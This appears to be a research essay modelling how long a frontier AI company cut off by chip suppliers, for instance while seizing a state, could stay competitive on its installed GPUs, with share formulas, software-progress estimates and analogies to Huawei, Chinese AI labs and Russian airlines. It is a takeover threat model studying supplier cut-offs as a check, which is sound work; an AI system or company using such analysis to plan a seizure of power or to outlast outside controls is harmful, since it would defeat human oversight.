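Failures of shared equipment can stop everything at once. Delta had eight system-wide outages during the first study, none of them caused by a GPU. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply. Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's table, but when the cooling for a whole hall fails, its chips have to shut down within minutes to avoid damage. Nvidia does not make most pumps, chillers and transformers, so a company could still buy new ones if Nvidia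 refused to supply it, unless the makers of that equipment refused too.

Chips in newer designs depend more on each other. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs in one liquid-cooled rack, and Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* warns that operators now have to manage problems across several connected trays at a time. A leak or failed connection could therefore stop dozens of healthy chips from working until someone fixed it. These racks have been in use for only about two years, so nobody yet knows whether they will last as long as the A100s.

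## How fast a cut-off fleet falls behind

A fleet that loses 3% of its chips a year shrinks slowly. At recent growth rates, the rest of the world would have more than two and a half times as much computing power after one year. A cut-off company would therefore fall behind mostly because others kept buying chips, and it would fall behind even if none of its own failed.

### Physical, accounting and competitive life

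Engineers usually use a chip's lifespan to mean how long it physically works, while accountants use it to mean the number of years over which a company spreads the chip's cost in its books. A company that pays $34,000 for an H100 and gives it an accounting life of six years records an expense of about $5,700 a year, after which the chip is worth nothing on paper. Companies set these periods partly by judgement. In 2025 Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five, and Meta lengthened its own to five and a half, but neither change affected how long the chips would run.

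A fleet's competitive life is how long it can match the work rivals can do with newer and more numerous chips. Epoch AI measured something close to this in March 2025. For each chip design, it measured the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. For five designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years. These figures are slightly too long, because developers often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it.

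A cut-off fleet would probably drop out of frontier training much sooner than that. The 3.9 years apply to a chip design, which developers could keep buying as their training runs grew. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If a fixed fleet needs three months to train a frontier model today, it would need 15 months to match the frontier a year from now, and more than six years to match the frontier a year after that. The company could use more of its fleet for training, but only until every chip was in use. If its largest run had used a fifth of its chips, using all of them would make up for one year of growth.

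### How a fixed fleet's share shrinks

Let *F* be the company's computing power when deliveries stop, and *R* the computing power of everyone else. The company's fleet wears out at a rate *w*, and everyone else's computing power grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, the company's share of the world's computing power is

s(t) = F·e^(−wt) / (F·e^(−wt) + R·g^t)

The term e^(−wt) is the fraction of the fleet still working. If 9% of the chips fail each year, the cautious upper estimate for a well-run fleet, then e^(−w) is 0.91 and *w* is about 0.094.

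A starting share of 10% is realistic for a leading lab. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. With *F* = 10, *R* = 90 and *g* = 2.6, the cut-off company has 9.1 units left after a year and everyone else has 234, so its share is 9.1 / 243.1, or 3.7%. After two years it has 8.3 units, everyone else has 608, and its share is 1.3%.

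| Starting share | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 6.2% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

SpaceX would start roughly at the first row, since its 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 were probably about 5% of the working total. Google as a whole would start near the last row.

Wear has very little effect on these numbers. If the company that began with 10% lost only 3% of its chips a year, it would have 4.0% of the world's computing power after one year and 1.5% after two. With no losses, it would have 4.1% and 1.6%. Whether GPUs last three years or ten therefore hardly affects how long the fleet stays competitive, unless losses are as high as IBM's.

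Two corrections would change this estimate in opposite directions. Epoch AI counts the chips that suppliers have sold without subtracting those that owners have retired, so *g* is a little too high. If everyone else also lost 9% of their chips a year, *g* would be about 2.5 and the company would have 3.9% after one year. Suppliers would also sell the chips they withheld to other buyers. If the company had been on course to grow as fast as everyone else, and its rivals bought its whole allocation, the company would have 3.5%.

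### Which growth rate to use

The factor of 2.6 is one year's growth in the world's capacity for 8-bit operations, from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an Epoch AI analysis of November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) similarly report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate, because chips from the last two years make up most of it.

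Older growth estimates are higher. Epoch AI previously put growth in total capacity at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and its analysts thought the total had roughly tripled in 2025. The 2023 boom, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold, explains part of the difference. Some data suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Bogaart and colleagues note that the slowdown is not statistically significant and may just be a lull between generations of chips.

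A lull seems the better explanation. Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, its newest generation, by the end of its July quarter, but recorded about $20 billion in the next three months. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs with TSMC, doubled its shipments of TPU computing power in one quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is more computing power than OpenAI's entire fleet had at the end of 2025.

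Still, investors have become nervous about AI spending, and growth in chip purchases could stop. If the rest of the world added the same number of chips each year as in the first, the company that began with 10% would still fall to 3.7% after one year, and to 2.1% instead of 1.3% after two. Its share would fall much more slowly only if other companies almost stopped buying.

The strongest rivals have been growing faster than the world total. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected it and Anthropic to grow about as fast in 2026. This is consistent with spending figures from November, when Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Spending is only a rough measure of computing power, because GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% by May, while newer hardware did more work per dollar.

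No lab can increase its computing power faster than the world's total for long. Epoch AI gives the example of two labs that together have a fifth of the world's computing power and quadruple it each year while the world's total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the factories' output. So *g* = 4 is a fair assumption for a leading rival over the next year or two, and a value nearer 2.5 is safer for longer periods.

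### How long a lead lasts

Someone who wants to stay ahead of a particular competitor cares less about share of the world's total. Suppose the company starts with *k* times its rival's computing power. The rival catches up when

k·e^(−wt) = g^t

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for *t* gives

t = ln k / (ln g + w)

The rival needs about eight months to reach a twofold lead at *g* = 2.6, and less than six months at *g* = 4. The first figure is ln 2 / (ln 2.6 + 0.094), or 0.693 / (0.956 + 0.094) years.

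| Initial lead | Rival grows 2.6-fold a year | Rival grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.6 months | 3.3 months |
| 2 times | 7.9 months | 5.6 months |
| 3 times | 12.6 months | 8.9 months |
| 5 times | 18.4 months | 13.0 months |

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the lead, a much bigger lead adds only a little more time. A company would need a fourfold lead instead of a twofold one to extend the eight months to sixteen.

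No lab had even a twofold lead over its nearest competitor at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI had 1.1 times as much computing power as Google DeepMind and about 1.5 times as much as Anthropic. If OpenAI's fleet had stopped growing then, DeepMind would have passed it in about a month at *g* = 2.6, and the estimates are uncertain enough that DeepMind may already have been ahead. Google could have given DeepMind close to a twofold lead over OpenAI by letting it use all of Google's chips.

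Rivals might also pool their computing power against a company that was seizing a state. OpenAI would then have had no lead, because the other four leading developers together used about 2.5 times as much computing power. The time in the table starts when the company's fleet stops growing, which may be weeks or months after a supplier halts shipments.

### What newer chips add

The calculations so far count chips in H100-equivalents. Newer chips are better for running AI agents than this measure reflects, because agents need a lot of memory and fast links between chips. An agent that writes software for hours builds up a long history of files, commands and results, which the system has to keep ready for the next step.

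SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* found that a B300 gave 12 times the performance per dollar of an H100 on one such workload, a replay of long sessions by coding agents on Qwen3.5, a Chinese model. The B300 had the benefit of four years of further hardware development, and it used 4-bit numbers where the H100 used 8-bit ones. SemiAnalysis defends this as a fair comparison of what an operator can actually run on each chip, but it isn't a controlled test of the hardware. Halving the precision of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the change of format might explain a factor of about two.

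The gap is much smaller on specifications alone. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300, a close relative of the B300, has about 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar at 2025 prices, after adjusting for number format. The rest of the gap probably comes from memory, software and the choice of workload. With short, unrelated requests, the gap could be much smaller.

Performance per dollar is also a poor measure of what a cut-off company can still do, because the company has already paid for its chips and can't buy more at any price. It is more useful for estimating what rivals get from their budgets. Output per chip and per megawatt are better measures of the company's own fleet.

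Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, measures both in its AgentPerf benchmark. The test adds simulated coding agents to a system until they slow down past a set limit. Nvidia published results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another large Chinese model:

| | GB300 NVL72 | H200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per GPU | 57.5 | 1.4 | 41 |
| Agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 | 24 |

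The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and Epoch AI counts the two as equal. At these rates, a cut-off fleet of 100,000 H200s could run 140,000 agents at once. A rival could match it with about 2,400 GB300s, which fit into 34 racks. Measured in H100-equivalents, the rival's fleet would be about 6% as large.

The comparison favours the newer system, though. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that Nvidia tuned the set-up for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis' own staff built the one for the H200, which may therefore have more room for improvement. The figures per megawatt count only the power that the accelerators draw, not cooling or networking. The slowest of the three service levels requires 30 tokens (fragments of words) per second according to Nvidia, but 20 according to Artificial Analysis.

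A cut-off lab could also design its models for the chips it has, which a benchmark doesn't allow. DeepSeek-V4-Pro probably leaves an H200 server with little spare memory for agents' histories. A smaller model would leave more, so a lab that knew it would be using H200s for years could narrow the gap substantially by accepting a somewhat less capable model.

Nvidia expects an even larger jump from its Rubin chips. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that a Vera Rubin rack does up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as a GB300 rack, which in turn does up to 15 times as much as the H100 and H200 generation. Nvidia made the Rubin measurement itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it. Each "up to" figure applies at whatever speed most favours the newer system, typically one that the older system can barely reach, so it would be wrong to multiply the two and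 conclude that Rubin is 450 times better than an H100.

An index measures the growth of the whole industry's fleet more reliably than any single benchmark. The index in Li (2026), *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, covers arithmetic, memory and communication between chips. By this index, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year that arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the average H100-equivalent became about 77% better at running agents.

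With *g* = 4.6, a company that began with 10% of the world's capacity for running agents would have 2.2% after one year and 0.4% after two. A twofold lead would last about five months. If the company's chips were newer than average, though, it would start with a larger share of that capacity than of the world's H100-equivalents.

The date of a cut-off also matters, because chips improve in spurts. Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI, but by only 6% a year until mid-2024. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation that includes the B300. A company cut off just after filling its data centres with a new generation might fall only slightly behind in chip quality for a year or more, while one cut off just before a new generation arrived would fall behind much faster.

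### When old chips remain useful

An old chip does as much work as it did when new. If 100,000 H200s can run 140,000 agents this year, those still working next year will run about as many per chip, whatever rivals have bought. Falling behind matters only for tasks in which someone else's computing power affects the result, such as training a better model than a competitor's or defending a network against a competitor's agents. If the company needs a fixed amount of analysis or programming, rivals' purchases don't affect whether its fleet is big enough.

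How far old chips fall behind also depends on the work. SemiAnalysis notes that older hardware can remain competitive on performance per dollar when it handles few requests at once, but falls far behind at high volumes. In AgentPerf, every system can serve more agents if each agent runs more slowly. Jobs that can run overnight therefore suit old chips, as do small models and small research experiments, but live services with millions of users who expect quick responses do not.

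Running costs would rarely be a reason for a cut-off company to switch off its old chips. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its accelerators, so 100,000 H100s need about 140 megawatts. At $70 per megawatt-hour, a year of electricity would cost about $86 million, less than 3% of the purchase price of the chips. A company with a limited power supply would normally replace old chips with new ones that do more with the same electricity, but a cut-off company can't buy new ones, so it has no better use for that power.

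Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's older generations tend to make up less than half of its chips' total computing power about four years after their introduction, mostly because so many new chips have arrived. Owners can keep renting out the old chips because demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them (Sevilla, 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*).

### Better software on the same chips

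Algorithmic progress means using better methods to get more capability from the same amount of computing. For example, a new training method might reach the same test score with half the computation. A cut-off company can keep making these improvements, since no supplier has to deliver them.

The usual estimate is that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level halves every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Epoch AI researchers published it in 2024, and the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, still uses it. At that rate, the same chips become about 2.8 times as productive in a year. A fleet that lost 9% of its chips and added none could, by the end of the year, do what a fleet 2.6 times its original size could have done with the old methods. In absolute terms, average software progress would give the company about as much as rivals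 get from a year of buying chips.

Newer figures mostly point to faster progress. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware can explain only a small part of that, since chips' performance per dollar rose about 1.5-fold a year. But these are market prices, so competition between sellers also lowered them. Developers also often train small, cheap models on the output of large ones, and someone must first train those large models on many chips.

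In 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that about 80% of the speed-up was due to AI doing research work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts in response in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

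All these estimates come from years when the leading labs were adding chips very quickly. There is a long-running dispute over whether a lab could keep up the same pace without new chips.

### Whether research stalls without more chips

Many researchers expect a shortage of experiments to slow AI research. A new training method has to be tested, and testing it takes chips. Suppose researchers spend 60% of a typical project waiting for experiments and 40% thinking and programming. If AI did all the thinking and programming instantly, the project would still take 60% as long, so research could be at most 1.7 times as fast. The AI doing this work would also need chips, which would leave fewer for experiments.

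Historical evidence supports this view. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Using experiments on small models and estimates from earlier research, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Much of the rest came from methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If the best ideas help only at sizes a lab has not reached, a lab with a fixed fleet can't use them and may not discover them.

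Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts that many methods help more in larger training runs, but thinks this makes little difference to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. That is roughly what a cut-off lab would hope for. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), he gives an invented example of a method that saves a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and 4 in one 100,000 times larger. Over a decade, such methods can make software progress look much faster than it would have been without more chips. But Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress every few months. Their training runs grow only modestly in that time, so most of the gains they record would have been available on the chips they already had.

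This is a good answer to Gundlach's finding, but it depends on how companies measure progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle the question. It also doesn't fully address the worry about waiting for experiments, because a method that works well on the existing fleet may still have taken hundreds of large experiments to find.

Attempts to measure how well researchers can replace chips have been inconclusive. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this using a decade of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In one version of their model, a lab could easily make up for scarce computing with more research labour. In another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra labour was almost no help without extra computing. Data from four companies is too limited to show which version is right.

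A cut-off lab's research would probably slow down but not stop. Epoch AI regards growing computing power as the main physical driver of progress, but it expects that companies could still research and train new models with a fixed amount. Better methods also mean that many experiments need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. A lab that stopped serving customers could give their chips to its researchers. If research had been using half the fleet, this would double the computing power available for research, the equivalent of six months' growth at OpenAI's recent rate. After that the lab would have no more chips to move, so the shortage should be much worse in the second year than in the first few months.

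### The share formula with software included

Let *a* be the factor by which the cut-off company's software improves each year, and *b* the factor for everyone else. The company's share of the world's effective computing power, meaning chips multiplied by the productivity of software, is then

s(t) = F·e^(−wt)·a^t / (F·e^(−wt)·a^t + R·g^t·b^t)

If *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel, and the company's share falls exactly as before. Software can't be relied on to keep a cut-off fleet from falling behind, mainly because rivals improve their software too and have more chips to run it on.

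For a slow rate, take the bottom of the 2024 estimate, in which the computing needed halves every 14 months. That makes software 1.8 times as productive after a year. For a fast rate, take METR's doubling of the historical pace and apply it to the central estimate. The computing needed then halves every four months, which makes software eight times as productive after a year. With a starting share of 10%, 9% of chips lost each year and *g* = 2.6, the results are:

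| Company's software | Rivals' software | Share after 1 year | Share after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Slow | Slow | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Slow | Fast | 0.9% | 0.07% |
| Fast | Slow | 14.7% | 21.0% |

At the fast rate, the company could do 7.3 times as much after a year as on the day of the cut-off, even with its losses. At the slow rate, it could do 1.6 times as much. So a fleet may become far more capable even as its share falls sharply.

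The third row shows what would happen if the pessimists were right about experiments and rivals kept buying chips. It is probably too harsh, because a stalled lab could copy some of what its rivals achieved. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, and some developers release models that anyone can download.

In the fourth row, the company must improve its software much faster than everyone else for two years while its fleet shrinks. To hold its share, it would need *a*/*b* = *g*·e^*w* = 2.6 / 0.91, or about 2.9. If rivals kept to the historical pace of halving every eight months, the company would have to halve every four. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is almost exactly that fast, and at that pace the company would end the first year with 9.9% of the world's effective computing power. It would end with 5% at the bottom of METR's range and 24% at the top.

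Such an advantage would have to be exclusive, because a rival that sped up by the same amount would cancel it. Anthropic's competitors use AI in their research too. Anthropic also sped up while its spending on computing was quadrupling every year.

A head start in software is more plausible than a permanently faster pace of improvement. If a company's methods are six months ahead of its rivals', each of its chips is worth about 1.7 of theirs. With a twofold lead in chips as well, its effective lead is 3.4 times. Against a rival whose computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, that lead would last about 14 months, or eight if the rival copied the methods at the start.

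## What happened to buyers who were cut off

Nobody has yet cut off a frontier AI company, so estimates of how long one could rely on its installed hardware are based on repair records and growth rates. But other large buyers have lost suppliers they depended on. In 2020, Huawei lost the foundry that made its best chips. In 2022, Chinese AI developers began to lose legal access to the best accelerators, and Russian airlines lost the support of Boeing and Airbus. All of them are still operating, though the loss has hurt some much more than others.

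### Huawei after TSMC

Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, designed its own processors and had TSMC make them. In May 2020 the US government barred chip makers that used American technology anywhere in their supply chain from selling to Huawei (Fortune, 2021). Every advanced foundry uses American technology. The rule allowed a 120-day grace period for orders Huawei had already placed, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Breaks Silence On Reports It Shipped Advanced AI Chips*, and TSMC's deliveries ended in September.

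Huawei had prepared by stockpiling chips. TSMC began making more of Huawei's main 5G base station chip in late 2019 and delivered over 2 million before the deadline, enough to last at least through 2021, according to CnTechPost's *TSMC reportedly helped Huawei stockpile 2 million 5G base station chips* (2020). The order was so large that TSMC's executives wondered whether they had underestimated world demand for 5G. Buying ahead was expensive, and Huawei's cash flow fell by 61.5% in 2020, to $5.4 billion.

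The stockpile protected base stations much better than phones. In August 2020 Barrett (2020) quoted a warning that Huawei would lose the 5G market "very fast" without TSMC, yet four years later it was still the world's largest seller of telecoms network equipment. Two million chips can supply base stations for a long time, but phones use up chips much faster, and Huawei sold about 190 million phones in 2020. Revenue from its consumer business, which is mostly phones, still grew by 3.3% that year but fell by about half in 2021, partly because Huawei had sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020 so that Honor could keep buying chips.

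Some of the stockpile lasted for years. A laptop Huawei released at the end of 2023 had a processor made by TSMC. 3DTested reports that TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to trace their origin, dated the processor's packaging to the last week of August 2020, about two weeks before the deadline.

Huawei returned to high-end phones in August 2023 with the Mate 60 Pro, almost three years after TSMC's last delivery. Heise's *Surprise* noted that TechInsights had traced the phone's processor to SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC had to make the chip without ASML's most advanced machines. SemiAnalysis describes SMIC's yields on such chips as poor, which means it has to discard many of them.

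AI chips have been harder to replace. TechInsights found TSMC silicon in Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Analysts had assumed that SMIC made Huawei's newer Ascend accelerators. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported that intermediaries had obtained about 2 million computing dies (pieces of finished silicon) from TSMC for Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* covers that report and disputes other parts of it. Huawei had also stored enough high-bandwidth memory for a year's production, according to CSIS sources cited by TrendForce. It had time because news of a US ban on memory sales leaked in August 2024, four months before the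 ban took effect.

Two million TSMC dies is a large supply relative to Huawei's needs. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) cites estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 older 910Bs by the end of March 2026. A 910C contains two of these dies and a 910B contains one, so those chips needed about 2.4 million dies. Even if Huawei lost a quarter of TSMC's dies in packaging, the rest would have covered about 60% of that total. So for several years after it was cut off, Huawei probably still relied mainly on dies that TSMC had made.

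Huawei's output is still small. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia, and that its latest chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. They estimate that Huawei's chips will provide roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia's, and expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

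### Chinese AI developers under export controls

US export controls on AI chips began in October 2022, when the government stopped Nvidia from selling the A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, and sold it legally to Chinese customers until the US banned those sales in October 2023. Later rules covered high-bandwidth memory and, from November 2026, rentals in third countries.

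Chinese companies kept the chips they had already bought. DeepSeek, an AI lab owned by a hedge fund, could use about 10,000 A100s that the fund had acquired before the export controls. It trained DeepSeek-V3, the basis of its R1 model, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. When V3 came out in December 2024, selling H800s to China had been illegal for 14 months.

Of these cases, DeepSeek's H800 chips come closest to the behaviour of a cut-off fleet. The ban ended deliveries of the H800 but did not affect the chips already in China, and DeepSeek used those to build a model that was 130 days behind the best American ones. That figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, and the best of them are Chinese. For each one, Raschka looks up its score on an index of AI ability and finds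 the date when a publicly available closed model first scored as high.

By this method, the best open-weight model was about three months behind on 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), when the company itself was only 52 days behind. But Raschka points out that the American labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

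The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which could matter more than general test scores in a struggle for power. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, put the gap at six to seven months. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and its GPT-5.5 162 in April, and the best closed models had since reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), who reported these scores in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some come from only a few tests.

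Even in general ability, the Chinese models may be more than three months behind, because developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's work, and the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks.

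Still, there is no sign that four years of controls steadily widened the gap. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in cybersecurity at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists average gaps in general ability of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The controls may still have had an effect, since Chinese developers might have caught up completely without them.

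The United States leads China by much more in computing power than in model ability. About 72% of the AI computing power that suppliers have delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one. The computation used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so if ability depended on computing alone, a ninefold deficit would put China ln 9 / ln 5 years behind, or about 16 months. Chinese labs are much closer than that. National totals only roughly indicate what one lab can use, but better methods and copying probably explain much of why the lag is shorter.

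Parrack argues that the computing advantage matters more than a few months' lead in research, because it lets American companies run more AI researchers, experiments and workers at once. Two countries with almost equally good models could therefore get vastly different amounts of work from them. Likewise, a cut-off lab could keep its models close to the frontier and still get far less work from them than its better-supplied rivals get from theirs.

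Chinese developers made up for the missing chips by training their models on the output of American models, and some also bought smuggled Nvidia chips or rented Nvidia chips in data centres just outside China, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Rentals alone gave China the computing power of about a million H100s in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). That is nearly as much as Anthropic used at the end of 2025, although many Chinese companies had to share it.

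Domestic chips helped less, especially with training. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips but had gone back to Nvidia's for training after persistent problems. Cottier and Bye estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much.

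The US has also allowed some sales, including licensed sales of the H200. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that if the US revoked those licences and also enforced its rules on smuggling and rentals, its advantage in computing power in 2027 would double from sixfold to twelvefold. This implies that licensed sales, smuggling and rentals would otherwise provide about half of Chinese companies' computing power that year. By 2030 the advantage could be from fivefold to seventeenfold, depending mostly on how many chips China can make.

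The November 2026 rule is meant to close the rental route. It also adds licence requirements for chips sent to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American labs are also trying to stop others from training on their models' output. Chinese models might now trail by up to nine months, according to Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). The effect of these measures won't be clear for at least a year, because the chips already in China will keep training models.

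### Russian airlines with Western aircraft

Boeing and Airbus stopped supporting Russian airlines after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The airlines lost authorised maintenance, easy access to original parts, software updates and help from foreign software engineers, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023). Nvidia could withdraw roughly the same kinds of support from a company that owns its GPUs.

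At the time, Russian airlines were flying 544 Airbus and Boeing jets. Foreign leasing companies owned more than two fifths of them and immediately asked for those jets back (Philip, 2023, *Russian airlines continue operating Western-made fleet by moving components from old aircrafts*). In March 2022 Vladimir Putin signed a law that let the airlines register the planes in Russia. Vadim Lukashevich, a Russian aviation expert, said in DW's *Sanctions* that the law "effectively meant we have stolen the planes."

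The owners' legal rights helped them very little inside Russia. They did better with aircraft that were abroad, 78 of which were seized, according to Russia's transport minister. Whether a lessor got its plane back depended mostly on where the plane was, and the same would be true of leased chips in a data centre that a rebellious leader controlled.

A year after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian airlines were still operating 467 Airbus and Boeing jets, down 14%. That fall is larger than the cautious upper estimate of 9% for AI chips, but the seizures of jets abroad may explain most of it. AirInsight had expected the airlines to last "months rather than years" without spare parts. The consulting firm Oliver Wyman predicted that the whole fleet could shrink by more than half by 2026, according to The Odessa Journal.

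*Sanctions Ground Fifth of Russian Aviation Fleet*, published by Jetsetter Guide and citing the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that 130 of the 673 aircraft (19%) at Russia's 11 main airlines could not fly in June 2026, four years after the cut-off. In a normal summer, the share is about 10%. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service reports in *russia's Aviation Industry Has No Replacement for Western Aircraft* (2026) that the head of Russia's aviation regulator expects airlines to retire 109 foreign aircraft by 2030 because they cannot fully service them. The Ukrainian service has a strong motive to stress Russia's troubles, and it calls this the most pessimistic scenario. But Russia has more than 700 Western-built aircraft, so even this forecast would leave most of them in service eight years after the cut-off.

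The planes have become less reliable. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that incidents doubled in 2023 even though there were fewer flights. The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025) reported that Novaya Gazeta Europe later counted more than 800 equipment malfunctions that led to cancellations or emergency landings between January and late November 2025, about four times as many as in the same months of 2024. The 2025 count relies on a channel that monitors incidents, so better reporting may account for some of the increase. Russia told the UN's aviation body that the lack of parts was endangering passengers, according to Live and Let's Fly, but it was asking for relief from sanctions and had a reason to stress the danger.

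Some of the danger comes from older planes that airlines keep flying because they can't buy new ones. A Soviet-built An-24 that crashed in July 2025, killing 48 people, was almost fifty years old and had never depended on Boeing or Airbus.

Russian airlines got replacement parts from other aircraft and from abroad. Intermediaries in China, India, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates have kept supplying Boeing and Airbus parts, according to JBizNews' *Russia’s Airlines Keep Flying as Shadow Parts Network Beats Sanctions*. Whole aircraft have also reached Russia. The Insider traced a jet built in 2011 that flew from storage in Istanbul to Oman in April 2026 and was in Moscow a month later with a Russian registration. Russia has not managed to replace the Western jets with its own, and passenger traffic fell in 2025 because the fleet had shrunk, according to Russian Life's *Turbulence (and Cannibalization)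 for Russian Airlines* (2026).

### Why none of these is a clean test

Huawei mostly needed chips to put in products and sell, so its stockpile shrank with every phone it made, whereas an AI company can use the same accelerator for years. The phones Huawei had already sold kept working, and they are a better comparison for an installed fleet than its sales figures. The collapse of its phone business therefore makes a cut-off look more damaging than it would be to an AI company, at least at first.

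The experience of Chinese AI developers, by contrast, understates the harm of a full cutoff, because they were never cut off completely. They kept getting Nvidia chips through various channels, and Huawei supplied others. They were also behind, so they could learn more easily from rivals' papers and models. A frontier lab that lost its suppliers would have few rivals worth copying until it fell behind.

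Russian airlines had to worry much less about obsolescence than a lab in a race does. A fifteen-year-old Boeing carries as many passengers as it did when new, and airlines elsewhere could buy any number of better aircraft without taking passengers from Aeroflot's domestic flights. The *g* in the share formula therefore hardly mattered to them, though it matters a great deal to the lab. But aircraft need new parts more often than chips do, and a plane with a doubtful engine endangers its passengers, whereas software can usually move a failed GPU's work to another one.

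All three buyers had a state's support. Russia changed its law to let airlines keep the planes, and China has spent heavily on its chip industry. The leader of an AI company would have no such help until the seizure had largely succeeded, and before that customs officers, courts and police would probably be hostile. One company is also much easier to watch than every trading firm in China.

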